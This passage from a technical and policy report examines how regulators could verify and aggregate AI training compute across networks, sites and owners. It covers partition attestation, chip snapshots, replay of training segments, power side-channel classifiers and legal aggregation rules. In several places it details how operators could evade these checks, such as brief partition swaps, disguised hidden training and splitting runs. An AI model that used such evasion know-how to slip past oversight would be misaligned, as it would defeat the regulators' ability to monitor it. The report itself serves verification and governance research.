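If NVIDIA added partition keys to the signed reports, a verifier could establish from the customer's network cards that 24,000 GPUs were able to exchange training traffic over the InfiniBand network. The verifier could not tell from the keys whether they did, because a partition can sit idle or hold several unrelated jobs.

The verifier would also want to know that no other GPUs could join the partition. The customer's own cards can't show that, because another card on the same network might have the same key in its table, so the verifier needs a report about every port. If each of the 60,000 GPUs has one InfiniBand port and each switch at the edge of the network serves 32 of them, 1,875 switches could supply those reports. The operator would have to turn on the switches' partition checks first.

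This is a completeness claim, but it is more manageable than those in earlier sections because it covers only one InfiniBand network. The subnet manager already searches the network for devices. NVIDIA also recommends giving it a file that lists every switch port and the device that should be connected to it, because a compromised network card could report a false identity. The subnet manager can isolate anything that isn't in the file. A verifier could compare the file with the switches' signed reports, but the cloud company writes the file and could include a machine it doesn't want to explain.

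Even a complete set of reports would cover only one network. NVIDIA warns that NVLink partitions don't isolate storage or other networks, and the same is true of InfiniBand partitions. The customer's servers also have front-end connections, which could carry gradients to machines outside the partition.

The customer might also hold a second partition. NVIDIA expects tenants to create one for each workload, and its *Networking Integrations* says that machines in different partitions can't communicate over those partitions, even if the same tenant owns both. Suppose the customer splits its 24,000 GPUs into two partitions of 12,000, each with a full copy of the trillion-parameter model. The switches would correctly report two isolated groups, but the groups might still train one model together through their front-end cards. Combining gradients at every step takes an average of 1.6 terabits per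 second in each direction, which two cards on each side could in principle carry if each had the 800 gigabits per second of NVIDIA's latest design.

The GPUs in the other two regions raise the same problem. Each region has its own subnet manager, so partition 257 in one is unrelated to partition 257 in another. To tell whether the customer's slices form one system, a verifier would need separate evidence about the links between regions.

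A signed partition is strong evidence about which machines can use one fast network together. That would satisfy a tenant worried about other tenants. A regulator could use it to avoid counting hundreds of unrelated customers as part of one cluster, but couldn't treat each partition as a separate cluster without checking for other paths between partitions.

### How often to check again

NVIDIA says confidential-computing attestation typically happens once, at startup. That suits a customer who wants to check a machine before giving it the key to a valuable model, but a network partition can change while the machines in it keep running.

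In NICo, a tenant can move a server to another InfiniBand partition with a single request, which the software normally applies within about a minute. Every 60 seconds, NICo also compares the network with its own records and reverses any changes made outside NICo to the range of keys it manages. It would not reverse the tenant's move, because the tenant requested it through NICo.

This could matter for low-communication training. Suppose the customer's two partitions exchange results every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes. Before each exchange, the customer moves some servers from the second partition into the first, then moves them back a minute later. At InfiniBand speeds, the transfer takes less than a second. The partitions would be separate 98.8% of the time, so a check at a random moment would have a 1.2% chance of catching the change. By the formula for random checks in the previous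 section, about 250 checks would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Over a 100-day run, that is one check roughly every ten hours.

A change counter would be better than frequent checks. The card or switch would add one to the counter whenever its partition table changed, and sign the counter together with the table. If two reports a day apart showed the same table and the same count, and the device had not restarted, the verifier would know that the table hadn't changed in between. The interval between reports would then affect only how soon the verifier learned of a change. NVIDIA's list of signed measurements for the ConnectX-8 doesn't include such a counter.

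NVLink partitions are harder to change back and forth. NVIDIA says altering them disrupts running work and tells administrators to reset the GPUs afterwards. In its example, some GPUs kept reporting an outdated partition number until the reset. A verifier that queried only the GPUs before the reset would get a wrong answer, so it should also query the switch.

The cloud company's records can also be temporarily wrong. When a tenant gives up a server normally, NICo waits for the DPU to leave the tenant's network before it deletes the record. If an administrator forces the deletion, NICo doesn't wait by default, and NVIDIA warns that the DPU may still be forwarding the tenant's traffic. For InfiniBand, NICo doesn't make a server available again until it has confirmed the cleanup. An attestation based on the cloud company's database could leave out a server that was still connected to the tenant's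 network.

### The cloud company as a witness

Network devices can sign partition numbers but cannot reliably identify the customer using each partition. The cloud company can, because it bills the customer. It could testify that two partitions on one campus and two more in other regions all belong to the same account, which would fill the largest gap in the signed evidence.

The idea of giving cloud companies this kind of role comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares companies that provide computing power to banks and airlines, which governments already require to identify customers, keep records and refuse service in some cases. It proposes that cloud companies protect AI systems from theft, record who uses how much computing power, verify what customers report, and cut off those who break the rules. Its unit of regulation is the legal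 entity that owns the data centers rather than any one building, so a customer's slices in several regions would appear in the same account.

Heim and colleagues note that cloud providers already have billing data and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this is probably enough to estimate how much computation a job used and to recognize certain types of work, such as training a very large model. Learning more detailed facts, such as which data a model trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data. They list making the classification of workloads hard to evade as an unsolved problem.

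Partition records would make this testimony easier to check. If the invoices show 24,000 GPUs but the switches' signed tables show 26,000 ports in the customer's partitions, the cloud company has to explain the extra 2,000 ports. A dishonest company would have to keep its invoices, network settings and signed reports consistent for months.

The cloud company would have some reason to underreport, because a customer with tens of thousands of GPUs is worth a great deal of money and the company may lose that customer by reporting too much. The company also controls the subnet manager, the DPUs and the NVLink control software, so unless the devices sign the settings themselves, the network evidence and the billing evidence come from the same interested party.

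The conflict is sharpest when the cloud company develops AI itself. Microsoft's Fairwater network is meant to serve both OpenAI and Microsoft's own superintelligence team, which may never receive an ordinary invoice. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use too, so that a developer can't escape them by not counting itself as a customer. This would close the legal gap, but the company would then be vouching for its own use, and a verifier should give its statements no more weight than any other prover's.

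Confidential computing also limits what an honest cloud company can see. For AI labs that rent dedicated servers, NVIDIA describes an arrangement in which the trust boundary includes the tenant's own host software and administrators but excludes the infrastructure owner while the work is running. The owner would still know how many servers it had rented out and how it had configured the network, but it would have less information to tell training from inference.

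No cloud company can see all of a customer's work if the customer also uses a competitor. Suppose the example customer moves the 12,000 GPUs in one region to a rival cloud and keeps training the same model. The first company's records would show the customer using fewer GPUs and sending some encrypted traffic to an outside address. The company could truthfully confirm every partition it had sold without knowing that the address led to another part of the same training run. Heim and colleagues describe a similar limit between countries, saying their scheme depends on many governments adopting it because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

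## Can the training run be attested instead of the cluster?

A customer who moves part of a training run to a rival cloud splits the records between two companies but is still training one model. An attestation could cover the model's training run rather than the machines. The operator would declare the model, the code and data that produced it, a series of saved versions of its parameters, and the total computation used. A verifier would check that these are consistent with each other, wherever the chips were.

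Much of the declaration could consist of hashes, which commit the operator to a file without revealing it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting parameters, the run's manifest and the final parameters. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a small prototype, the training platform signs such hashes itself, so a developer can't change the files later without detection.

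Under a treaty, though, the platform would belong to the prover. And a hash shows only that a file has not changed since the operator published the hash. The verifier still needs evidence that this data and code produced this model, and that the chips did nothing else.

### Snapshots from random chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that starts from the chips. (Chinchilla was a large language model.) It works as follows:

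1. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the work and copies whatever part of a model is in the chip's memory. The operator keeps this snapshot, and the chip stores a hash of it.
2. The operator also keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints (saved copies of the whole model).
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of owners. They check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
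4. For each hash, the operator has to supply a transcript that accounts for the snapshot. A small cluster that both sides trust re-runs parts of the training to check the transcript.
5. The verifier can then use the transcript to see whether the run broke a rule.

The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each snapshot.

Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. If a share q of all chips took part, each chip takes f snapshots a day, and the inspectors examine s chips after t days, the chance of finding at least one relevant snapshot is:

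1 − (1 − q(1 − e^(−ft)))^s

Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, so about 95% of the chips used in a training run would hold a snapshot. If a run used 1,200 of the 120,000 chips on the two example campuses, inspecting about 240 chips would give a 90% chance of detecting the run.

The formula doesn't depend on where the chips are or how they are connected. If the same 1,200 chips were spread over 100 sites, inspectors would still need to examine 240, provided they drew their sample from one list. If the sites had different owners and the verifier audited only one owner, the share q could be tiny. Shavit therefore suggests that an international verifier treat all owners as one. Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of 10^25 operations.

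Chipmakers would first have to build the logging firmware. It would need to find the model's parameters in memory and detect when a chip is doing unrelated work, such as climate modeling. Shavit has no reliable method for detecting unrelated work, and would exempt some chips until somebody finds one.

### Re-running a sample

A transcript is useful only if the operator can't forge it. Researchers had already defeated earlier proof-of-learning schemes for checking transcripts. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combined several tests to make forgery harder.

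The most direct test is to re-run a segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The result won't match exactly, so the verifier divides the difference by the distance the parameters moved during the segment and accepts the segment if the ratio is small.

Re-running training takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues added lighter tests for every segment. One relies on a model briefly doing better on text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no improvement on its declared data, the operator's claim to have trained on that data is probably false. They also require the operator to compute the run's random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single item then changes the starting parameters and the order of all the data, which makes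 it very hard to work backwards from a finished model to a false but convincing dataset.

The experiments mainly used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, with 8.8 billion tokens and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The tests that would need only about 1.3% of the original computation exposed transcripts that joined two unrelated runs, but they missed extra data that the operator had trained on and not declared. Re-running the affected segment revealed the extra data, even when the addition was only 5%. A modest addition in a few segments could still go undetected, because the verifier might not re-run those segments.

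If m segments are false and the verifier re-runs a random share r of all segments, the chance that it re-runs at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − r)^m.

| Share re-run | 1 false segment | 10 false segments | 100 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

Suppose a 100-day run on the two example campuses is divided into 8,640 segments of 100 steps. Re-running 1% of the segments would occupy 1,200 H100s for another 100 days. If the operator had spread undeclared training over a tenth of the segments, the verifier would almost certainly find some of it. If the operator had packed the same work into a few segments, the parameters would have moved unusually far between checkpoints, which the verifier could notice without re-running anything. Sampling is therefore a good way to check a run's total computation, but a poor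 way to rule out a backdoor, which an operator might insert with a handful of examples.

The operator has to commit to all the checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will choose. *OVIG* (2026) follows this order and has a committee replay the chosen intervals. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed. At the end of each pass through the data, the operator combines the checkpoints' hashes into a single hash and publishes it, then deletes all segments except those selected by a random draw.

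Large language model training runs often make only about one pass through the data, so they would need shorter periods to benefit. Even without deletion, the storage looks affordable. At up to 16 terabytes per checkpoint, the example run would need about 138 petabytes, which would cost about €2.5 million at the hard drive price given earlier.

### Exact replay and its price

The tolerance in these comparisons leaves some room for forgery, but it is necessary because computers round after nearly every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that this happens between different kinds of hardware, and even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently.

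The company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance in a real training run. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. Gensyn's software fixes the order of every addition, including those between machines, and keeps the data in the same order however many GPUs take part. Gensyn published a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single NVIDIA or Apple GPU, or on a CPU, and should get the same bits.

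Training this way on the full 48 GPUs was about five times slower than with standard software, even before hashing, which added six seconds to steps that typically took 28. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the hashing delay by running the hashing on the GPUs, but a developer with a billion-dollar cluster would be unlikely to accept the remaining slowdown. The run was also small, at about 4 × 10^21 operations, while training Grok 4 took more than 100,000 times as many.

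*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a compromise with much less overhead. The software makes a short fingerprint of the model and the data at every update, and signs the fingerprints in a chain so that nobody can remove or insert one unnoticed. During training, it also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. With models of up to 2 billion parameters on two GPUs, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It caught nearly all data substitutions large enough to poison a model.

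However, the program that signs the chain runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't copy or imitate it. That may be good enough for a public leaderboard, which is what they built it for, but a government with months of physical access would be much harder to defend against.

Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid both replay and disclosure because they let an operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step and combine the proofs into one certificate for the run. Speed is again the problem. Liu and Sharma cite one system that needs just under a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters, and the example model has 100,000 times as many parameters.

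*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the work by proving a narrower claim about a finished checkpoint, based on how well it performs. Because of this, the proof's size doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and the proof can't support a claim about how much computation the run used.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A verified transcript shows what some of the chips did. The operator can show that they did nothing else by accounting for their time. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of each chip's activities. The verifier checks the entries, then determines whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. In the strongest version, each chip would sign a record of its own work that identifies the job by its hash. Baker and colleagues also consider estimating total use from outside with sensors such as power meters, which inspectors could add to existing chips.

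The accounting of operations has to be very precise. At 30% of peak speed, the 120,000 chips in the example could do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If the operator declared a run of that size but reached 33%, it could finish in 91 days and use the other nine for about 3 × 10^25 operations, enough for 60 runs the size of Covenant-72B. The verifier therefore has to know how efficiently the declared job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

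Workload classification is less demanding because it only identifies the type of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. Training is distinguishable mainly by the brief dip in power when the chip updates the parameters.

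They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A classifier not trained on a given disguise detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed inference with updates to a small set of added parameters, and the classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the power dip raised this to at least 98%.

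Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the GPU's built-in readings instead, with 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. This method needs no probe, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's software reads the telemetry and could replay old readings.

In the newest test, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200 doing its declared work and then looked for anything different. This method needs no examples of forbidden work. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden within inference, typically in three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 120,000 GPUs would set off nearly four false alarms a second, so a verifier would need to combine readings from many chips.

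The method also depends on an honest reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to 340 honest ones, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training and raised no alarm.

None of these classifiers can identify which run a chip is working on. Two companies training separate models might produce much the same power trace as two halves of one run. Classification can support a registry by checking the hours the operator lists as inference, but the transcript has to connect the chips to a particular model.

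### What several sites change

Nobody appears to have tested exact replay on a run between distant sites. The likely difficulties depend on how the sites share the work.

If the two example campuses combine gradients at every step, the verifier has to repeat the work of both. Two companies that trained a model together would therefore both have to submit their data, perhaps to a trusted cluster that neither controls.

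Fixing the order of additions between sites might add little overhead if there are only a few sites. In Gensyn's tests, the exchange took 13% longer than NVIDIA's standard method with two machines, but three and a half times as long with six. Between two campuses, Gensyn's method would send no more data than the ring all-reduce described earlier.

Low-communication training makes some of the checking easier, because a verifier can replay the work one site does between exchanges without replaying the other sites' work. The software already has to collect the site's result at each exchange, so the operator could commit to that result then, along with the site's starting state and data. A verifier with a machine like those used for Covenant-72B could probably repeat one participant's 20-minute round in about the same time, if the verifier had the numbers left over from that participant's earlier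 rounds.

With asynchronous exchange, the result of training can depend on the order in which updates arrive, as well as on the data and the code. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the next version of the model can depend on which group of chips has its update arrive first. The software would have to log the order of arrival, and a replay would have to follow that log. An operator could falsify the order and recompute everything afterwards, but would gain little if the verifier mainly wanted to know the total computation.

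Mixed chips are probably a bigger obstacle. A verifier would need some of each kind, a generous tolerance for differences in the results, or slower software like Gensyn's, which doesn't support Google's TPUs. Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator could instead re-run a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments and repeat the request until a segment was short enough to check independently. The verifier would still need at least a little compatible hardware.

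A transcript is much better than a network map for settling the cluster's boundary, because it can expose a site that the operator left out. Suppose the operator declares only the first campus, but the second also supplies gradients. If the transcript lists only the first campus's data, the segments won't reproduce. If it lists all the data, the segments will reproduce, but the run will have needed twice as much computation as the first campus could plausibly provide. This works however the second campus sent its gradients, including through storage or over a cable that no inspector had found. A site that did only a few percent of the work could still go undetected, because its contribution could fall within the uncertainty about efficiency.

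### Where a run begins and ends

These methods fit a run that starts from random numbers, works through a fixed dataset and stops. Developers often don't train this way, so an operator might be able to choose where a run begins and ends, just as it can choose the boundaries of a cluster.

The simplest way for a developer to cheat would be to report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random parameters generated from a known seed. But companies have good reasons to continue training an existing model. A workable rule could allow this if the new transcript includes the old model's hash and carries over its training history. The unit of attestation would then be all the runs that produced a model rather than a single run.

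Reinforcement learning breaks another assumption, because the data doesn't exist until the model generates it. Shavit sees no obvious way to commit to such data in advance, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't cover it. They do describe a version for datasets that arrive one after another, with a new seed for each. That might suit a system in which the sampler delivers its attempts in large batches, though nobody seems to have tried it. The operator could label each batch with the hash of the model version that produced it, which would let a verifier check the sampler's work as well.

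Leaving the sampler out would understate the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the sampler generates four tokens for each one the learner trains on, the sampler does more of the arithmetic. Yet a classifier would label its work inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

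Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, makes the choice of boundary even more important. Take a 100-billion-parameter student that trains on 10 trillion tokens written by the trillion-parameter model from the two campuses:

| What the run includes | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^24 |
| Also writing its training data | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Also training the teacher | About 3.3 × 10^26 |

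The largest total is more than 50 times the smallest, although the student is the same throughout. Synthetic data causes the same problem over longer chains, since the teacher may have been trained on an earlier model's output. Including every ancestor could eventually make all of a company's past training one run and count the same teacher again for each student. It seems more practical to limit the run to updates of one line of parameters and attach separate records for generated data. A rule could then specify which records to add to the total.

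If the example campuses train separate copies of a model for 100 days and average them once at the end, they are doing low-communication training with a single exchange. There is no obvious number of exchanges at which two runs become one. Choi and colleagues' tests would reject the merged model as a forgery, because averaging checkpoints is one of the forgery methods they are meant to detect. A transcript would need to allow for a declared merge and include a complete history for each copy.

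Some work leaves no trace in the final model. Gensyn's run had to restart several times from saved checkpoints and repeat some steps, and developers also abandon whole experiments. If the registry of chip-hours omits this work, honest operators will appear to have done computation they can't explain.

### The run that nobody declares

All of these checks begin with a model the operator has declared or a chip the verifier can inspect. An operator could submit a flawless transcript for one model while training another on different chips, and even replaying every step of the transcript wouldn't reveal the second model.

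Run attestation therefore still needs a completeness claim, but about chips rather than cables. The claim is that every chip that could matter is on the list and that the operator has accounted for how its time was used. Shavit's directory of owners is meant to provide that list, but chips that companies have already bought are hard to add, and many lack the security features needed for reliable logging.

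Even a small gap in the directory matters. If 1% of the example operator's chips were missing, those 1,200 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 100 days at 30% of peak speed, enough to train Covenant-72B six times.

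## How can rules add up compute that is split among sites and owners?

Even with a complete directory of chips, a regulator would have to decide which chips' operations to add together. A threshold applies to some unit, such as a cluster, a training run or a company, and an operator that can choose its own units can keep each one small. Kryś and colleagues call the deliberate division of a training run to avoid oversight "compute structuring". Modelling published by MIRI suggests that thresholds on cluster size are not enough on their own to prevent this. A threshold also needs an aggregation rule, which specifies when separate amounts of compute count as one.

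Suppose a regulator has a record of every piece of computing work. Piece i took c_i operations and carries a label k_i, such as the name of a training run or an owner. This label is the aggregation key. The total for a label k is

C(k) = the sum of c_i over all pieces with k_i = k

and the rule applies if C(k) exceeds the threshold. Replacing a key with a broader one merges groups, so no piece of work ends up in a smaller total than before. But some keys cut across each other. If two companies train one model together, the run contains work from both companies, and each company may also have other runs.

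### Adding up everything behind a model

The European Union's AI Act adds up the computation used to train each model. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which gives its provider extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and sells or releases it in the EU, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Legislators amended the Act in May 2026, but the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows the chapter on these models in effect since August 2025. Enforcement began a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

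The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a formula for estimating the total from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the average share of that speed in use. If the number of chips changes, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The formula has no term for location or network speed, so the 100-day run on the two example campuses would total about 3.1 × 10^26 operations even if the chips were in 23 buildings. The run would pass 10^25 operations in a little over three days.

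The guidelines also settle several questions about what counts as part of a training run. If a developer merges separately trained models, the computation used to produce all of them counts, regardless of how often the copies exchanged results. The computation used to generate synthetic data also counts, including for samples the developer threw away, unless the data is publicly accessible. Developers do not have to count evaluations, failed experiments or the training of a "teacher" model.

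Whether the 100-billion-parameter student model described earlier exceeds the threshold depends on these choices. Its own training falls below the threshold, but adding the compute used to generate its private training data brings the total above it, even though the teacher's training is not counted.

Ownership still matters when a different company continues the training. The European Commission treats all later work by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. Another company usually becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained on the two campuses, a third is about 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's threshold of 10^25. If the second company can't learn or estimate the original figure, the limit drops to a third of the Act's threshold, which is about 30 times lower. The Commission expects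 few modifications to be this large for now, and its guidelines are not binding.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a simpler rule for models whose past training compute is unknown. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of any model that predates the agreement, regardless of how much compute the original training used.

When many organizations train a model together, the Commission would usually regard the coordinator as the provider. The coordinator of a run like Covenant-72B would then be responsible for the whole model, including work on machines it didn't own. That run used well under 10^25 operations but more than 10^23, the level at which the Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose and applies lighter duties than at 10^25.

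California's SB 53 also counts compute by model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. If the two campuses trained a model for only 50 days, each would perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, but the model's total of about 1.5 × 10^26 would exceed it. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so its count could be lower than the Commission's for the same model.

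### Owners, customers, purposes and countries

Regulators can cap the number of chips one company holds without knowing what the chips are doing. The US government briefly adopted such a cap in its "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. Under one type of authorization, a company could bring up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents to a single country by the end of 2027. The two example campuses would together use 120,000 of that allowance if both were in that country, whether or not a cable connected them.

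The diffusion rule also capped imports by country. Most countries outside a group of close US allies could each import up to about 50,000 H100-equivalents in total from 2025 to 2027 under ordinary licenses, which is fewer than one example campus holds. Smaller orders did not count toward the country's total but were limited to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year for each recipient. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

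BIS, the department's export-control bureau, returned to a country limit in January 2026, when it allowed some previously restricted chips to go to China. According to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, exports of each type of chip may not exceed half of that chip's total US sales. CNAS estimates that this would allow China about 850,000 of NVIDIA's H200s. However, the administration can approve exports above the limit. Because the limit is set per chip type, China's total also depends on how many types the administration licenses.

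A country cap limits a country's total stock of chips but doesn't show which chips work together. It can also miss chips that a country's companies rent abroad. Rules based on the end user follow the customer instead. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to describe how their Chinese customers screen users, and to identify remote users from countries of concern. The rule is meant to exclude certain users, not to add up their compute, but an aggregation rule could use the same information. That information would be particularly useful in the earlier example of a customer who trains one model on two companies' clouds, since neither company owns all the chips.

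Adding up compute by common control captures more than adding it up by owner, because it includes parent companies and subsidiaries. SB 53 uses common control, but only to add up revenue. A developer has additional duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. "Affiliate" includes any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries. A compute rule could use the same definition so that a developer couldn't reduce its total by putting each data center in a separate subsidiary.

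The remaining key for adding up compute is its purpose. The preamble to the AI Act counts compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. This can include work at a site that never exchanges gradients with the others, such as a campus that only generates attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning. Using this key also requires judging what the operator intended.

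The table applies each key to the two campuses.

| Key | Rule that uses it | One company, one model | One company, two separate models | Two companies, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | AI Act; SB 53 | Added | Separate | Added |
| Owner | Diffusion rule's company cap | Added if in the same country | Added if in the same country | Separate |
| Common control | SB 53, for revenue | Added | Added | Separate unless the companies are affiliates |
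| End user | Diffusion rule's limit for each recipient | Added | Added | Separate unless they share a customer |
| Purpose | AI Act's preamble | Added | Separate | Added |
| Country | Diffusion rule; 2026 ceiling for China | Added if in the same country | Added if in the same country | Added if in the same country |

Adding up compute both by owner and by training run is useful because each total covers a case that the other misses. A rule could apply when either total exceeds its threshold, with a higher threshold for owners so that the rule doesn't cover every large cloud company.

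### Banning joint work and checking for it

The draft treaty's test is whether chips "are networked to perform workloads together". That is the conduct its drafters worry about, but an inspector at a single site may be unable to see it.

The clause is still useful as a ban. It lets employees know what they may not help with, and a court could enforce it using messages, job logs or a witness as evidence. Routine inspections, though, need a rule based on something inspectors can observe without first discovering the whole operation.

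The draft contains both kinds of rule. It forbids countries to split up clusters or move chips between sites to escape monitoring, but proving a violation may require evidence of why somebody moved the chips. It also requires each country to submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and number of chips, their connections, and serial numbers where available. Countries must give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. An inspector who finds a registered chip in the wrong building therefore has evidence of a violation without knowing anyone's motive. MIRI's later amendment on memory had a similar aim, since inspectors can count memory but can't see a distant partner.

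Thresholds on training runs are harder to check from outside. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true total, which is reasonable for a company planning a run. But for the two campuses, a 30% error is about 9 × 10^25 operations, enough to train nine more models at the AI Act's threshold. The chip-hour accounting described earlier would need a much more precise figure.

California's legislature anticipated part of this problem. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It has to consider whether people outside the company could verify that a developer or model is covered. But legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis.

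### Cash deposits and company takeovers

Banking law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A US bank must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. It must also add together cash deposits made at any of its branches on the same business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. The evidence is in the bank's own records, such as account numbers, identity documents and the times of deposits.

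A separate law forbids people to break up transactions in order to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. Prosecutors must show that the person meant to avoid the report, and they can use a pattern of deposits or what the customer told a teller as evidence. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required proof that the defendant knew breaking up transactions this way was a crime, but Congress removed that requirement the same year.

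Both laws can work even when no single bank sees all the transactions. Banks must also report suspected structuring of $5,000 or more, and the Treasury can compare reports from different banks. An AI regulator could similarly collect reports on amounts of compute well below the level at which its main duties begin. The draft treaty likewise starts monitoring well below the level at which it bans training.

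Unlike cash deposits, the parts of a training run have to exchange results at some point or be combined at the end, which can leave evidence in network records or in the model's history. But a cloud company may not know whether a customer's GPU-hours went into training, while a bank can count every dollar the same way.

Takeover law can treat investors as a group even if they have no common owner. Under Britain's Takeover Code, investors "acting in concert" generally have to offer to buy everyone else's shares if they together reach 30% of a company's voting rights. Acting in concert means cooperating under a formal or informal agreement to gain or consolidate control. To decide whether investors are doing so, the Takeover Panel can consider share registers, messages, financial ties and the timing of purchases. It also presumes that certain parties, such as a company and its subsidiaries,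 are acting in concert unless they show otherwise.

When adding up compute, a regulator could similarly presume that two large sites are working together if they share a controlling owner and have a link fast enough for joint training. The operator could rebut this with training transcripts that account for each site's work separately. This would put the burden of proof on the operator, which has the records. The AI Act already does something like this for capabilities. A provider whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train may argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but has to supply the evidence.

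The presumption would be less useful for two unrelated companies, because a regulator might have no reason to examine them together. Training runs have no equivalent of a target company's share register, where the investors in a takeover eventually appear, unless the law requires the final model's developer to list each partner's contribution.

### Records that connect chips to a total

If each registry entry linked a chip's serial number to its site, owner, current customer and declared training run, the regulator could add up the same records by any of these and compare the totals. This would also help account for every chip-hour.

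The draft treaty's register contains some of this information but doesn't list customers or training runs. Broken chips stay on the register until officials certify their destruction, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap. Scher and colleagues would use sales records to find existing chips and would track new ones from the factory through installation in a declared facility.

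Ownership records show which registry entries belong together, but they can be misleading. According to CNAS, Huawei, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, likely used another company, Sophgo, to obtain nearly three million chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A registry based on the name on the order would have assigned those chips to the wrong owner. A regulator would need to find out who controls and funds the buyer, and check again after delivery.

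Cloud customer checks can reveal who is using rented chips, but they depend on the cloud company's willingness to report. CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect Chinese companies to report against their government's wishes. Even if companies are willing, Kryś and colleagues think a run split among several clouds would be difficult to detect unless the companies shared information. Instead of sharing it with each other, the companies could report to one regulator, as banks do, using the same identifier for each customer. A hash of the declared training transcript could serve as a common label for the run.

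Inspectors check whether the paperwork matches the equipment. The draft treaty suggests that they should be able to reach every covered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. A country with too many sites to monitor would have to consolidate them. The draft relies partly on intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, and its drafters think these agencies could probably find data centers of around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

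Employees may be the best source on joint work between sites because they know why a link exists and which model the sites are training. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, and also suggest interviewing staff. Both methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. More people probably need to know about a run that involves several companies, which gives whistleblower programs an advantage where ownership records are weakest. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or violations.

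### Burden, mistaken grouping and confidentiality

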